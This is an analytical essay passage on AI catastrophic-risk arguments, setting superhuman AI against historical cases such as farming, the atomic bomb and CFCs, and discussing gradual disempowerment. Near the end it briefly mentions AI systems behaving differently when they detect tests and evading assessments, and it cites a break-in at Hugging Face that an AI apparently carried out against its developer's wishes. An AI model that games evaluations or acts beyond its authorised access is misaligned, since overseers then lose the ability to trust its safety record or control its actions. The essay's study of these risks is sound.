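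Modern governments have some advantages over those of 1800. They count deaths and unemployment every month and pay benefits to people who lose their jobs, and in democracies nearly all adults can vote. These institutions, which the weavers of Bolton lacked, are a good reason to expect less suffering from the same amount of disruption, provided that the disruption leaves them working.

### A problem with no second attempt

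Engineers normally make a technology safe by building it, watching it go wrong and improving it. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book predicts that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, think this approach will fail. It can work on an AI that is too weak to do much damage, they argue, but once an AI is strong enough to defeat everyone, nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Methods developed on weak systems therefore have to work on the first strong one. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but not repair in flight. They want governments to ban the development of such strong systems everywhere.

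Physicists faced a question of this kind in 1942, when they asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this on a small scale, so they had to get the answer right on paper. Their successors miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954.

The AI problem is harder than the atmosphere question in one way and easier in another. The physicists could calculate from measured properties of atoms, but nobody has a similar theory of what a much more capable AI would do. However, AI has improved in steps, whereas an explosion either ignites the air or does not. The failures of 2026 came from systems too weak to do lasting damage, so they gave engineers some of the practice that the physicists could not get.

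The main dispute is whether that practice will help with stronger systems. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two extra years of study could greatly reduce the risk. Yet he also says that learning about alignment from the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yudkowsky and Soares could say the same about using the models of 2026 to study a superintelligence. Amodei is betting that the remaining gap is much smaller, but nobody has shown how to measure it.

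Several developers would each have to succeed at their first attempt. If six developers each had an independent 90 percent chance, the chance that all six succeed would be 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Amodei hopes that carefully built AI will help people defend themselves against AI that others build carelessly, so that one failure need not be fatal. That could work if the careful developers are ahead, and they are racing to be ahead for this reason.

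### Losing influence a little at a time

AI might cause a catastrophe without turning against anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more and more of that work, people may lose their influence through a series of reasonable steps. A company replaces some staff with AI because its competitors have. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies then listens to them more, and they use their influence to loosen the rules that protect everyone else.

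Suppose workers produce 70 percent of a country's output and half of them go on strike. Output falls by 35 percent, and the government has to listen. If workers produce 10 percent, the same strike reduces output by only 5 percent, and the government may decide to wait.

The adoption of farming closely resembles growing reliance on AI, because nobody chose farming's final result, and competition and lock-in kept people from going back. A country or company that refused to rely on AI might lose out to its rivals, as the last foragers lost out to farmers.

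The comparison with farming and industry fails at an important point, because kings still needed peasants and factory owners still needed workers. In Britain, newly enfranchised workers probably helped to get the sewers built. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could weaken the people who would demand a remedy for its harms. The strongest objection is that people's influence does not depend only on their economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic even though its government earns a large income from oil without needing many workers to produce it. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and working people have a reason to support pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves.

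OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this worry because it would limit AI even if the AI did exactly what people wanted. The company argues that people might not control something vastly beyond their understanding, however well it behaved. Others might give up control on purpose. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

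### How far the comparisons go

| | Farming | Industry | Atomic bomb | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousands of years | About a century | 12 years from idea to use | 13 years from theory to treaty | Disputed, from a year or two to decades |
| Who could have restrained it | Nobody | Parliament, in part | A few governments | A few producers and governments | A few companies and governments, for now |
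| Cost of restraint | Losing land to farmers | Giving up later gains | Possible defeat in war | Moderate | Possibly very high |
| Acts without an operator | No | No | No | No | To a limited degree |

No single past case matches AI. AI has few leading developers, and a similar concentration helped with controlling CFCs. But those developers expect enormous gains, and that kind of expectation made the atomic bomb hard to stop. Someone who argues from one case can therefore reach almost any conclusion, depending on the case they pick. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with historical examples of similar harm. In the discussion that followed, its author conceded that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. Because the examples are all failures, they show that each kind of harm is possible but not how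 often people avert it.

The number of developers may not stay small. If others catch up, an agreement among today's leaders would cover a shrinking share of the danger unless it also covered the supply of chips.

The past cases help least with the last row of the table. An agreement on CFCs had to bind only the companies that made them, because the chemicals could not act on their own. The break-in at Hugging Face happened although OpenAI did not want it, so a treaty that every company obeyed would still leave the problem of controlling the AI systems.

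Tests are also less trustworthy for advanced AI. Asbestos does the same harm whether or not it is being tested, but a capable AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. NDTV Profit's account of Amodei's plan includes the concern that powerful models could evade assessments. A long safety record would then be weaker evidence for an AI system than for a chemical.
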